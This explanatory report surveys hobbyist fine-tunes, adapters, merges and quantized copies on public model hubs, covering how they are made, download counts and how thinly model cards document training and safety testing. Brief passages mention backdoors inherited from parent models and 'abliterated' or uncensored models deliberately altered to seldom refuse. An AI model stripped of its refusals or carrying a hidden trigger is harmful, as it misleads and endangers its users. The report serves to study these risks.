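# The quality and safety of hobbyist fine-tunes and merges on public model hubs

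## How hobbyist models are made and shared

Hobbyist models are altered copies of openly released AI models. Someone outside the laboratory that trained the original downloads it, changes it, often on a home computer, and uploads the result to a hub, a public website for sharing trained models. The largest hub is Hugging Face, owned by a company of the same name. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models of all kinds. Civitai, another hub, specialises in image generators.

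The practice first spread with image models. According to Longpre and colleagues, thousands of people began making add-ons for particular artistic styles after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022. It spread to text models in early 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA model and enthusiasts found they could run it on their own computers. The Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, one of their main meeting places, is named after the model.

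Laboratories usually test a model before they release it, but the normal process of changing and re-uploading a model doesn't require anyone to repeat those tests on the altered copy.

### Weights, official releases and refusals

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that hold what the model learned in training. The "8B" in a model's name means it has eight billion of them. Anyone who has the file of weights can run or change the model without asking permission. OpenAI keeps the weights behind ChatGPT on its own servers, so nobody else can upload an altered version.

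An official release is the model as its laboratory publishes it, commonly in two forms, base and instruct. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes the stages that produce them. In pre-training, the expensive stage, the laboratory trains the model on massive amounts of text. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both are plausible continuations. In post-training, the laboratory trains the base model on curated pairs of instructions and responses, adjusts it to people's ratings of its answers, and may add training meant to reduce harmful output. This produces an instruction-trained, or "instruct", model, which behaves like a chatbot.

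Models learn to refuse requests mostly in post-training, so their refusals depend on the data the laboratory used at that stage. *TuCo* (2025), a study of how much fine-tuning contributes to individual answers, lists the training data behind several open models. Meta included safety data for Llama 2 and Llama 3, as did Google for Gemma, while the developers of Mistral and Vicuna tuned their models only to follow instructions. The refusal rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model declines, can therefore differ considerably between models before hobbyists modify them. A Mistral derivative that seldom refuses may refuse as often as Mistral itself, so the fair comparison is with its parent model.

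A model's restraint comes partly from its weights and partly from the system prompt, which is text that the software places before every conversation. *TuCo* reproduces a system prompt for Llama 2 that contains instructions to give helpful answers without harmful, toxic or illegal content. People who run the model at home choose this text themselves.

### Four kinds of derivative

A derivative is anything made from an official release, directly or indirectly. Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a documentation page for uploaders, distinguishes four kinds: fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies.

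A fine-tune is an existing model that someone has trained further on new data. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes a lot of memory. For each weight being trained, the software usually stores a running average of recent corrections and another of their squares, which it uses to set the size of the next adjustment. For a model with 8 billion weights, that adds 16 billion numbers, or 32 GB at two bytes each, on top of the model itself. According to *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), this memory use was one of the key motives for LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the method behind most adapters.

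LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a second matrix to them. For example, a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA adds a matrix of the same size, BA, which is the product of a matrix B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns and a matrix A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The model then computes with W + BA. Training changes only B and A, which together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 entries, or 0.8% of the number in W. The number of columns in B and rows in A, here 16, is called the rank.

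A low rank limits what training can do, since every change to the big table has to be a blend of 16 patterns, but it is enough for many purposes. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported quality equal to or better than full fine-tuning on four language models. On the largest, GPT-3 with 175 billion weights, the method trained 10,000 times fewer weights than full fine-tuning and used a third of the memory.

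The finished adapter is a small file that works only with the original model. Unsloth's *Fine-tuning LLMs Guide*, a beginner's manual from a developer of free training software, puts its size at about 100 MB, compared with 16 GB for the full weights of an 8B model. The hobbyist can also add BA to W permanently and upload a complete model. Many "fine-tunes" on a hub may therefore have begun as adapters, and their listings need not show this.

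To make a merge, a hobbyist combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, without further training. The simplest method is to average the weights in each position. The parent models normally descend from the same base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that without this common origin, weights in the same position have unrelated functions, so averaging them makes no sense.

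A quantized copy of a model stores the same weights at lower precision. Laboratories typically publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so 8 billion weights fill 16 GB, which is more than many home graphics cards hold. At 4 bits each, the same weights fill about 4 GB and fit on a decent gaming laptop. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, so a typical compression program splits the weights into small groups, stores a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest available step. The copy is close to the original but not identical, and the difference has to be measured.

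Quantization also reduces the memory needed for training. QLoRA, a variant of LoRA, stores the original model at 4 bits and trains an adapter on top of it. Unsloth lists a minimum of 6 GB of graphics memory for training an 8B model with QLoRA, compared with 22 GB for plain LoRA. For a 70B model the figures are 41 GB and 164 GB, which explains why hobbyists mostly work on small models.

### From download to re-upload

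Imagine a hobbyist, Ines, who writes horror stories and wants a model that can keep up a narrator's voice over many pages.

Ines starts by picking a parent model. Unsloth advises beginners to take a small instruct model, such as the 8B version of Llama 3.1, because an instruct model needs less new data than a base model. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of developers' discussions on Hugging Face, found that discussions of fine-tuning centre on smaller models, which present fewer hardware barriers. Ines could also build on another hobbyist's fine-tune. Her model would then inherit whatever is in it, possibly including a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. She could test the parent before building on it.

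Next Ines needs a dataset, usually a table with a question or prompt in one column and the desired answer in the other. She can write it herself, download one from the hub or have a chatbot generate it. Unsloth warns that the quality and amount of the data will largely decide the result. Most people won't read a few thousand rows, though, so bad material can go unnoticed. Some rows may contain harmful advice. Others may contain questions from public tests of ability, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on those questions will score higher on the tests than its ability warrants. Ines can choose whether to screen the data for both problems.

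Ines can do the training run on her own graphics card or use one through the browser with Google's Colab or Kaggle services. Unsloth supplies ready-made scripts that run free on both. Axolotl is another free tool. Its *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework* describes a single configuration file that controls the whole job, from preparing the data through training and evaluation to compression. The package now includes documentation for AI coding agents, so Ines can have an agent write even that file.

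During training, Ines watches the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from her examples. In Unsloth's experience, a loss between 0.5 and 1 is often a good sign, while a loss of zero could mean that the model has memorised the examples. For testing, Unsloth suggests chatting with the model to see whether one likes it, or setting aside 20% of the data as a test. It also mentions automatic evaluation tools, but cautions that they may not match the user's own criteria. Chatting and testing on held-back horror stories can show Ines whether the model has learned the new task, but they are poor guides to whether it still refuses what its parent refused, or whether it has got worse at arithmetic. To find that out, she would have to run a set of harmful requests and a general ability test on both the parent and the derivative, and compare the results. For a small model this would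 take a few extra hours at most, but nobody expects her to do it.

If she also likes someone else's fine-tune of the same parent, she can blend the two with mergekit, a free program. Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues (*Arcee's MergeKit*, 2024) designed it for people with no coding experience and for machines as modest as a laptop without a graphics card. In the web version, she provides a Hugging Face access token, a name for the new model and a configuration file, which she can base on ready-made examples. When she clicks "Merge", the program combines the weights and uploads the result without pausing for anyone to try the model first.

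The text on Ines's new hub page is the model card. Hugging Face wants a card to cover the model's intended uses and limitations, training, datasets and evaluation results. *Building a model card*, a chapter of the company's course on language models, recommends filling in as much as possible but tells newcomers that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models". Ines may report her tests on the card, report that she did none, or leave the page almost blank.

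The uploader names the model's parent or parents in one field of the card, and the hub can assemble these entries into a model tree, which consists of an official release and all its descendants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) describes the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 147 members at the time. Eighteen derived directly from IBM's release, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own, yet the tree ran to five generations. A tree is only as accurate as these entries, and a model may be missing from it if its maker left the field empty.

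A stranger can download Ines's model, quantize it to make it smaller, and upload the copy under another account. Three groups that specialise in repackaging models this way together accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads, according to Longpre and colleagues. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises people who publish quantized versions to link them to the original and document differences in performance. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) found that developers on r/LocalLLaMA often posted such copies without any standard evaluation, which left users unsure how a 4-bit version compared with the original. Ines can also quantize the model herself, using an export function that Axolotl added in September 2026.

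End users can run these models on their own computers with a program called Ollama. Hugging Face explains that a single command with the account and model names downloads a compressed copy and starts it, using a 4-bit version by default where one exists. One of the four example models in that explanation is an "abliterated" Llama 3.1. The word is slang for a kind of uncensored model, one that someone has deliberately altered so that it seldom refuses requests.

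Ollama has to wrap each message in the model's chat template, the pattern of markers used in its training. It automatically selects one from a list of common templates, based on the template recorded in the model file. Hugging Face explains that if the file doesn't record one, the uploader can add it to the repository by hand. *When Models Meet Users* reports that many community tutorials still rely on hand-written templates and that developers confuse the formats. A sound model can give poor answers with the wrong template, and the user will probably blame the model.

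The copy on this person's computer differs from the official release because it has been through a further round of training, perhaps a merge, and compression. If the laboratory ran safety tests, it ran them on the official release, before these changes.

Hobbyists do test models informally. Lee and colleagues saw forum members challenge makers who had picked flattering benchmarks, report failures of highly praised models, and pool their results to compare 8-, 6-, 5- and 4-bit copies of a model. Some makers responded with new tests or better versions. However, the researchers chose the posts with the most comments within each topic, which favours examples of this kind of scrutiny. Models that nobody discusses don't receive it. The complaints the researchers describe also concern performance far more than safety.

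### Who makes them

Writers and role-players like Ines make up a large share of the users of open models, and probably of the makers. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many different models, found that role-play was the largest single use of open models and that programming was also prominent. The figures include official releases as well as derivatives, and Longpre and colleagues regard OpenRouter's users as a limited sample, but evidence from forums is consistent with the finding. Lee and colleagues found that forum members wanted uncensored fine-tunes for horror fiction and erotic role-play, and resented commercial safety filters as paternalistic. One member compared a restricted model to "a dull knife that can't cut". Makers in this group often aim for a low refusal rate.

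Others use hobbyist models for privacy and control. One forum member used language models in therapy and could not send patients' words to an outside company. Another had a working set-up break after an unannounced update to a commercial service, which cannot happen with a model stored on the user's own disk.

Another reason to retrain open models is that they handle some languages badly. Forum members complained about this, and Linåker and colleagues, who interviewed 17 developers from 14 open model projects, found that better language representation was among the motives. The interviewees came from research institutes and large companies as well as volunteer groups, so although the motive is well documented, it is unclear how many hobbyists share it.

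Hobbyist models also attract students and tinkerers, because a mistake costs almost nothing once they have the hardware. One member of r/LocalLLaMA calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (word fragments) at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Lee and colleagues also found many members making money by selling custom solutions, fine-tuned systems or installations on a client's own premises.

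The term "hobbyist" has no clear boundary on a hub. Longpre and colleagues attribute 38.7% of downloads since the start of 2025 to unaffiliated users, 37.0% to companies and 9.6% to community groups, but an unaffiliated account may belong to a schoolchild, a professional engineer working in their spare time or a one-person business. Joint work makes the term even harder to apply. WizardVicunaLM, one of the models in the study by Lee and colleagues, began as a single forum member's fine-tune. Other members then donated computing power, trained it in sizes from 7 to 30 billion weights and shared the results as quantized copies. For quality and safety, the maker's day job matters less than whether an organisation with a testing procedure stood behind the model or one person could publish it alone.

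## Counts of the models, their makers and their downloads

*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counted 2,669,509 models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, and *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) gives 3,265,679 for 23 November, so the hub grew by about 2,200 models a day between those dates. It had grown faster before that, since 733,656 of the models present in February were less than six months old, or about 4,000 for each day of that period. Either people now upload fewer models or they delete more, but the totals can't show which.

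These totals cover models of every kind. Only 441,895 models in November, or 13.5%, carried the tag for text generation. The rest include image generators, speech recognisers, classifiers and models whose uploaders chose no tag. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, a twentieth the size of the 8B models that hobbyists often fine-tune, so the typical download isn't a chatbot either.

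Many of the listings also contain very little. Wu and colleagues excluded every repository under 300 MiB because they had noticed that small ones often held no model. This removed half of the models more than six months old. The cutoff is crude, since it also excludes typical LoRA adapters. Of the 967,002 remaining models, only 66,909 had two or more "likes" from the hub's users.

### Family trees

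Laufer and colleagues made the largest map of how models on the hub descend from one another. They collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then public and identified each model's parentage from its tags. For instance, the tag "base_model:finetune:" followed by another model's name marks a fine-tune of that model. They drew an arrow from parent to child for each parentage tag.

The map has 191,072 fine-tune links, and most of the trees are broad and shallow. Laufer and colleagues counted 119.8 million pairs of sibling fine-tunes, so the average fine-tune shares its parent with about 1,250 others. If each parent had ten fine-tunes, there would be about 860,000 pairs. The actual count is much higher because a parent with n fine-tunes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of siblings, so a few parents with thousands of fine-tunes produce most of the pairs.

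Long lines of descent are less common. The map contains 40,922 chains of parent, child and grandchild, and 10,965 chains of four generations. Since a fine-tune normally has one parent, about 21% of the recorded fine-tunes have a grandparent and 6% have a great-grandparent. Some of those chains include an official instruct model that a laboratory tagged as a fine-tune of its own base model, so fewer than 21% can be fine-tunes of another outsider's fine-tune. A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Adapters and quantized copies seldom have descendants.

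Models derived from the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent, at least in their metadata. Hobbyists tend to loosen the licence, shorten the model card and cut the list of languages, usually to English alone. Some do retrain models to serve neglected languages, but the general trend is towards listing fewer languages. An uploader who lists only English may be describing the new training data, though, and the model may still handle its parent's other languages.

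The fine-tune links cover only about a tenth of the models on the hub. A model without a parent tag may be an original, an abandoned test or an unlabelled derivative, and the map does not distinguish between them.

Wrong tags seem to be a smaller problem than missing ones. Ritch's method, which compares two models' weights directly, contradicted the stated parent in 2 of 101 cases. In a handful of others it found a closer match than the one listed. Eight related models were tagged as derived from the instruct version of Qwen3-1.7B, but their weights were about a hundred times closer to the base version. A study of how far their refusals had changed from their parent's would have compared them with the wrong model. The 101 labels were not a random sample of the hub, so the error rate is only a rough guide.

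### How many of each kind

The published studies don't give a full breakdown, by number of models, of derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized copies. This would be useful because each type carries different risks.

Laufer and colleagues report 191,072 fine-tune links. They also compared licences across 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, which presumably include the other three kinds of link. If so, fine-tunes make up at most 60% of recorded links. They say that merges are considerably rarer than the other kinds, but give no number.

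Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to classify 2,875 of the most popular models by hand, since the hub's metadata often lacks the details they needed. In 2025, models that involved quantization accounted for 12.2% of downloads in this group, up from 3.8% the year before. LoRA and similar methods accounted for 8.8%, and merges for 1.3%, down from 3.8% in 2023. Because the sample includes only popular models, it can't show what the less popular majority looks like.

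The number of derivatives counted for a model family depends heavily on the definition. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on the state of open source, counts more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models, or over 200,000 including every model that tags Qwen. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, follow about 1,500 official language models and count a derivative only if it has more than five downloads and isn't a repackaged copy for home use. Under this stricter rule, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while the share of Meta's Llama fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Evidence from 2023 and 2024 about hobbyist models therefore mostly concerns descendants of Llama and Mistral, which are no longer the usual parents.

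Even a careful count of uploads can overstate the number of projects. *The ATOM Report* shows a spike in June 2024 and attributes it mostly to spam that got past its filter. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) includes a census of public adapters for seven widely used models, taken on 24 November 2026. Ten accounts had uploaded 32% of the sample, which also contained duplicates and successive snapshots of the same training run.

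### Makers and repackagers

None of these studies counts the people who make the models. Hugging Face reported 13 million users in 2025. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported more than 18 million in September 2026, when NVIDIA agreed to buy the hub for $12.9 billion. Both figures include people who only download models.

Longpre and colleagues measured whose models people download. Unaffiliated users' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2023 to 39% in 2025, while companies' share fell from 69% to 37%. Most of the unaffiliated users' gain came by 2023, the year after Stable Diffusion came out, when they had 34%. They had 40% in 2024. Their share also depends on the period used, and was 33.8% among models created in the year to August 2025.

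The 39% of downloads is not all home-made fine-tunes. One account, Bingsu, has 5.3% of all-time downloads in the study's ranking, nearly all from two models. One is a set of image detectors and the other, judging by its name, is a mirror of someone else's model. The share also depends on who is credited. A download of a compressed Qwen model from a hobbyist's page can count for the hobbyist or for Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues consider both methods valid and use the second for some analyses.

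Accounts that only compress and redistribute models matter more than their modest contribution suggests. The largest, lmstudio-community, supplies models for LM Studio, a program for running them at home. It received 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. The other two large repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, received 5.4% and 2.6%. Hugging Face says that such intermediaries "now steer a meaningful portion of what typical users can run". Lambert and Brand exclude repackaged copies from their derivative counts, which makes sense for measuring new work but hides this influence. A badly made copy from lmstudio-community would probably reach more people than thousands of ordinary fine-tunes combined.

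### How concentrated downloads are

Everyone who has studied the downloads agrees that a few models account for most of them, but the published figures for how few vary widely.

About 0.15% of the models on Hugging Face take half of all downloads. A study by Longpre and colleagues took the top 200 models of each of the 265 weeks from June 2020 to August 2025. Many models stayed in the top 200 for months, so the 53,000 weekly places went to only 2,875 different models, which account for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's report gives the same percentage for the 200 most-downloaded models, or 0.01% of the total. This appears to be a mistake in restating the study's result, since all four people who wrote the report also worked on the study.

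Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026) give a much more extreme figure in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*: 0.0015% of models account for 95% of all downloads. On a hub of two million models, that is 30 models. They mention the figure in passing, without a time window or counting method, in a paper mainly about little-used fine-tunes that outperform official releases.

| Source | Models | Share of downloads | How counted |
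|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 2,875 (0.15%) | 49.6% | June 2020 to August 2025, one download per user per day |
| Hugging Face | 200 (0.01%) | 49.6% | Apparently the same data, misquoted |
| Kahana and colleagues | 0.0015% (about 30) | 95% | Not stated with the figure |

Using a different time window doesn't close the gap, at least in Longpre and colleagues' counts. Their ten most-downloaded models of all time account for 16.2% of downloads, and the tenth accounts for 0.8%. No lower-ranked model can have a larger share than the tenth, so the top 30 can account for at most 16.2 + 20 × 0.8, or about 32%. For models created in the year to August 2025, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 29%.

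Those figures leave out repeated downloads, which could make a big difference. But raw counts don't produce 95% either. In a blog post, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, the analyst Friedman took a snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten had 24.8% of the downloads within that group and the top 100 had 53.4%. Any thirty models therefore had less than 53.4%, and including the other three million models would lower their share further.

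Kahana and colleagues may have written 0.0015% when they meant a fraction of 0.0015, which is 0.15% of models, or about 3,000. It is quite believable that 3,000 models account for 95% of raw downloads. Or they may have used the hub's all-time counter, which old models and models with many automated downloads may dominate. Neither explanation for the discrepancy has been confirmed, and the 95% figure is best not relied on until someone can reproduce it.

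### What a download count misses

Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the hub counts every request for certain files as a download, including HEAD requests, which ask for a file's details without fetching it. For most models, the counted file is a small one called config.json. A program that checks for updates each time it starts can therefore add to the total daily without downloading anything new.

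Many downloads are made by software rather than people. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular program for running models, whose automatic tests repeatedly fetch a small model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses. To reduce the effect of repeated downloads, they count one download per user per day, and in many of their analyses they count only downloads within a year of a model's creation. Coding agents now add to the traffic. A summary on news.baeke.info (2026) describes a new Hugging Face dataset of agents that call the hub directly.

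Raw download counts include a great many repeat downloads. The top model in Friedman's snapshot had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1% of the total for its group of 3,000 models, so the group's total was about 2.8 billion. The hub normally displays downloads from the last 30 days. If the snapshot does too, those 3,000 models received more raw downloads in a month than the 2.2 billion that Longpre and colleagues counted for 851,000 models over five years. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025), an older dataset, lists one model with 2.17 billion all-time downloads.

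Download counts miss other uses. A company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. Cloud services keep their own copies, and some people use other hubs, such as China's ModelScope. AI World points out that LM Studio's users need to download a model only once to keep using it.

The errors don't affect all kinds of derivative equally. A forum answer, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, explains that a repository without a recognised file registers no downloads, while each file counts in GGUF, the usual format for quantized copies. In another thread, *Downloads not being tracked*, a maker of LoRA adapters found that the hub recorded downloads for some of them and none for others. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these fit the official rule. They suggest that the hub undercounts adapters and may overcount quantized copies,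 so even a complete breakdown of downloads by type would be skewed.

Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face adds in *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?* that the count depends on VPNs, changing network addresses and how the company removes spam. In the thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users even report that all-time totals have gone down, with no confirmed explanation.

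Likes are a poor substitute for downloads. Wu and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.36 between likes and monthly downloads, where 1 would mean that the two put models in the same order. Lambert and Brand are more optimistic about downloads, and argue that all available usage data show similar trends. They see the rise of Chinese models in both downloads and OpenRouter traffic, but the two measures rank individual makers differently. Qwen leads by far in downloads, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi led among open models on OpenRouter in January 2026. Since the measures disagree even about some of the most popular models, they are unlikely to be precise about a fine-tune with 40 downloads.

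This uncertainty makes it hard to tell how much the long tail matters. Kahana and colleagues report that over 90% of models get 15 or fewer downloads a month, and that the official versions of one small Qwen model get more than 80% of the downloads in its family tree. Those figures suggest that hobbyist models matter little, while the cleaned-up counts of Longpre and colleagues suggest they could matter more. In those counts, about a million models with fewer than 200 downloads each share 2.4% of the total. Some 848,000 models fall between that group and the 2,875 most popular models, and they have 48% of all downloads, or roughly 1,250 each on average. Many of these are official releases or small classifiers, and nobody has worked out how many are hobbyists' chatbots.

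Download counts also don't measure how much people use a model. A test script may download a famous model a million times without anyone reading its output, while thirty people who download Ines's horror model might talk to it every evening for a year. So if a survey finds that one in ten uploaded fine-tunes has some fault, the share of users who encounter a fault could be much lower or higher than one in ten.

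## Studies of model cards and interviews with their authors

For most hobbyist models, the only evidence of how the maker trained the model, or whether they tested it, is what they wrote on the model card and in its tags. Researchers have analysed hundreds of thousands of these cards and tags, and one team has interviewed some of the people who write them.

### What a good card contains

Mitchell and colleagues introduced the model card in 2019 as a structured report on a model's intended uses, test conditions and limitations. Hugging Face's template follows the same idea. It also has a field for bias and optional fields for citation, technical specifications and environmental impact (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025, *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain*).

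Filling in a model card properly takes a lot of work. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza et al., 2025) reports that makers following Hugging Face's guide should explain what they tested, how, and what they found. They should test for safe use as well as accuracy, and list any problems under "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Guides of this kind usually divide the job between developers, managers and specialists in the social effects of technology, but a hobbyist like Ines, the horror writer, would have to fill all three roles herself.

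A useful card for a fine-tune could be much shorter than that. It would list the exact parent model, the training data and their sources, the method and settings, and the results of testing the parent and the fine-tune side by side for ability and refusals.

### How many models have a card

Laufer and colleagues found model cards for 67% of the 1.86 million models in their map of the hub. The median card has 238 words, but a few very long cards raise the mean to 436. Lengths range from 11 characters to about 2.8 million words.

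Most models without a card also have no recorded parent or children. Nearly every model in a family tree has a card, although some of these cards contain only a few characters. On average, a derivative's card is about half as long as its parent's. A shorter card is not always worse, since a maker can reasonably link to the parent's card instead of copying it.

About 30% of derivatives have cards with the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Laufer and colleagues found these words only on fine-tunes and adapters, which suggests that training programs write the text at the end of a run. A program can reliably record settings and software versions, but it can't explain what the maker wanted the model for or warn of faults that nobody looked for.

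Well-known laboratories also publish thin cards. Stalnaker and colleagues cite an OpenAI image-recognition model with 5.8 million downloads whose card contained little except basic settings and software versions.

### What makers disclose

Stalnaker and colleagues collected the metadata of 760,460 models in July 2024. The metadata listed a parent model for only 15.4% of them and a training dataset for only 9.9%, although nearly all of them must have been trained on one.

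The researchers relied on the machine-readable fields, so they could have missed information that makers gave in ordinary prose. To check this for licences, one of them read the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models without a licence tag. Sixteen had licence information elsewhere, nine of them only through a link to GitHub, so most of the models without a tag did lack licence information. The check covered only licences, and makers may be more likely to describe their data in prose than their licences.

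Many of the entries that do exist are wrong or ambiguous. The team found 675 models that listed themselves as their parent and one that listed the same parent 64 times. In 16,477 cases the uploader gave a parent's name without the account it belonged to. Forty models share one such name, "roberta-base". Another 34,159 references to datasets matched nothing on the hub, possibly because the datasets were private, deleted or hosted elsewhere, or their names were misspelt.

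Chakraborti and colleagues checked how often model cards report evaluations and risks. They started with the 700,072 repositories on the hub in June 2024 and kept the 456,545 models that were ready to use, about 88% of which individuals had made. The team used a Hugging Face tool to detect filled-in sections of the cards, then removed placeholder text such as "More information needed". After this step, they found much less risk documentation than an earlier study had. Makers reported some kind of evaluation for 15.9% of the models and risks or limitations for 2.2%. About 0.1%, or some 450 models, had both of these and an estimate of carbon emissions.

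Neither figure shows how many makers ran a safety test. A single accuracy score on the new task would count as evaluation, and a stock warning that language models can be biased would probably count as documentation of risks.

More popular models have fuller records. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads in a snapshot of 2.9 million. The study used a program that converts each repository into a standard inventory and scores its completeness. Of these models, 39% had a named dataset and 25% had training settings.

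| What the maker states | Stalnaker and colleagues: all public models, 2024 | Chakraborti and colleagues: ready-to-use models, 2024 | Erfan and colleagues: over 100 downloads, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | 37.8% | – | 73.1% |
| Parent model | 15.4% | – | – |
| Training dataset | 9.9% | – | 39.4% |
| Training settings | – | – | 25.4% |
| Any evaluation | – | 15.9% | – |
| Risks or limitations | – | 2.2% | – |

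Erfan and colleagues also report that the model-card part of the inventory was only 19.5% complete on average, and that no model scored above 50%. These scores are harder to interpret because they probably reflect the program's limits as well as information the makers left out. The program found a meaningful description for just 211 of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe when the average card on the hub has over 400 words. It also looks for details such as an "autonomy type", which it found for none of the models.

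The figures for the whole hub include many models that were never meant for anyone else and don't need a risk assessment. Stalnaker and colleagues found 5,660 models called "ppo-LunarLander-v2", most of them probably practice exercises, 3,900 called "test" and 1,727 called "my_awesome_model". However, the ten most common names cover only 3.6% of the models, so obvious exercises explain just a small part of the gap.

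Makers who disclose one kind of information about a model tend to disclose others. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 7,092 models whose makers had released the training data and whose size they could verify. Of these, 23% had an evaluation and 8% had a section on risks. The odds of having documented risks were about 2.5 times as high for models with an evaluation as for those without, after adjusting for model size, popularity, team size and other features. Larger teams documented risks more often. Medical and financial models were no more likely than others to have documented risks. Among fine-tunes on a public leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have any.

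### Training methods, parents and datasets

An adapter's configuration file is a better source than its card, because the file records the training method and the adapter won't run without it. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected 49,982 of these files to choose realistic methods and models for a safety experiment.

LoRA accounted for 48,007 of the adapters, or 96%. The next most common method, with 640, was prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of numbers that the software places in front of the user's text. Experiments on LoRA are therefore relevant to far more uploads than experiments on any other adapter method.

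Qwen was the most common parent family, with 13,421 adapters, followed by Llama with 6,679, Gemma with 5,661 and Mistral with 3,908. These are counts of uploads, and a few busy accounts can add thousands.

Much less is known about the datasets. The most frequently named dataset, a collection of labelled tweets, appeared on only 432 adapters, or 0.9%. The top five together accounted for 2%. Only two of the five were suitable for training a chatbot, since two others are for classifying short texts and one is a benchmark. Either makers use a huge variety of data or most of them don't name what they used. Low disclosure rates elsewhere suggest that the second explanation matters a great deal.

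Even a completed dataset field may be useless. Laufer and colleagues found that the most common entry across the hub was "imagefolder", a generic label for a folder of pictures.

The tags also give some evidence of how people train models. In Stalnaker and colleagues' list of the most-used parent models, the highest-ranked Llama model was Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B, with 2,363 recorded descendants. Meta's own version wasn't in the top ten. Training on a 4-bit copy suggests QLoRA, so this ranking probably reflects training by hobbyists.

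Records are most complete for information that software requires. Nearly every adapter has a configuration file listing its method and settings, because it can't run without them. Most makers don't say where their training examples came from, since no software requires that information. Full fine-tunes and adapters already merged into a model's weights don't have these configuration files, so the files cover only some hobbyist models.

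### What nobody records

Data cleaning is mostly invisible in model cards. Two models trained on the same named dataset would have identical tags, even if one maker removed harmful answers and test questions and the other used the dataset unchanged.

Readers of a model card also can't see discarded runs, which can make a model look better than it is. Suppose Ines trains twenty versions that are all equally good and tests each with a benchmark whose random error is about one point. The best of the twenty will score nearly two points above its true level by luck alone. If she uploads that version with its score and doesn't mention the other nineteen, readers will overestimate the model even though her card is accurate.

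It is also hard to tell how much training data came from commercial models. Stalnaker and colleagues found 1,416 cases of uploaders entering a model in the dataset field. Some may have trained on that model's output, while others may have filled in the wrong field. Model makers can have a reason not to disclose such training. Meta's Llama 3 licence, for instance, allowed fine-tuning but prohibited using the model's output to train a competing one.

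Commercial models can also influence a fine-tune indirectly. Taraghi and colleagues found 257 adapters whose makers named UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with several answers to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored those answers, and the scores determine which ones a new model learns to prefer. A reader would have to look up the dataset to learn that GPT-4 was involved.

### Why makers write so little

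In *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who had documented generative models on Hugging Face or GitHub. The interviews lasted 30 to 65 minutes. The team coded the transcripts by theme and, with permission, compared them with documentation from nine participants.

Few of the 17 participants were hobbyists in the ordinary sense. Three worked only as individuals, and another five combined individual work with a job in industry or academia. The paper attributes no quotation in its findings to any of these three who worked only as individuals. The team had sought out makers of popular models, and six participants had models with more than 1,000 downloads a month, far more than most on the hub. All lived in the United States or the European Union and had volunteered to talk about documentation. They probably care about it more than most uploaders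 do, so their reasons for writing little of it deserve attention.

Many of the developers interviewed thought nobody would read their documentation. Two whose teams had written careful sections on bias said users hardly responded to those sections. One who makes storytelling models said people skip the card and ask questions on Discord. *When Models Meet Users* offers some support for this impression. Its sample of 662 discussion threads on Hugging Face included 72 about documentation and tutorials but only four about bias or moderation. Those threads concern 38 popular models, mostly official releases. Users of obscure fine-tunes may behave differently, but they are unlikely to be more demanding.

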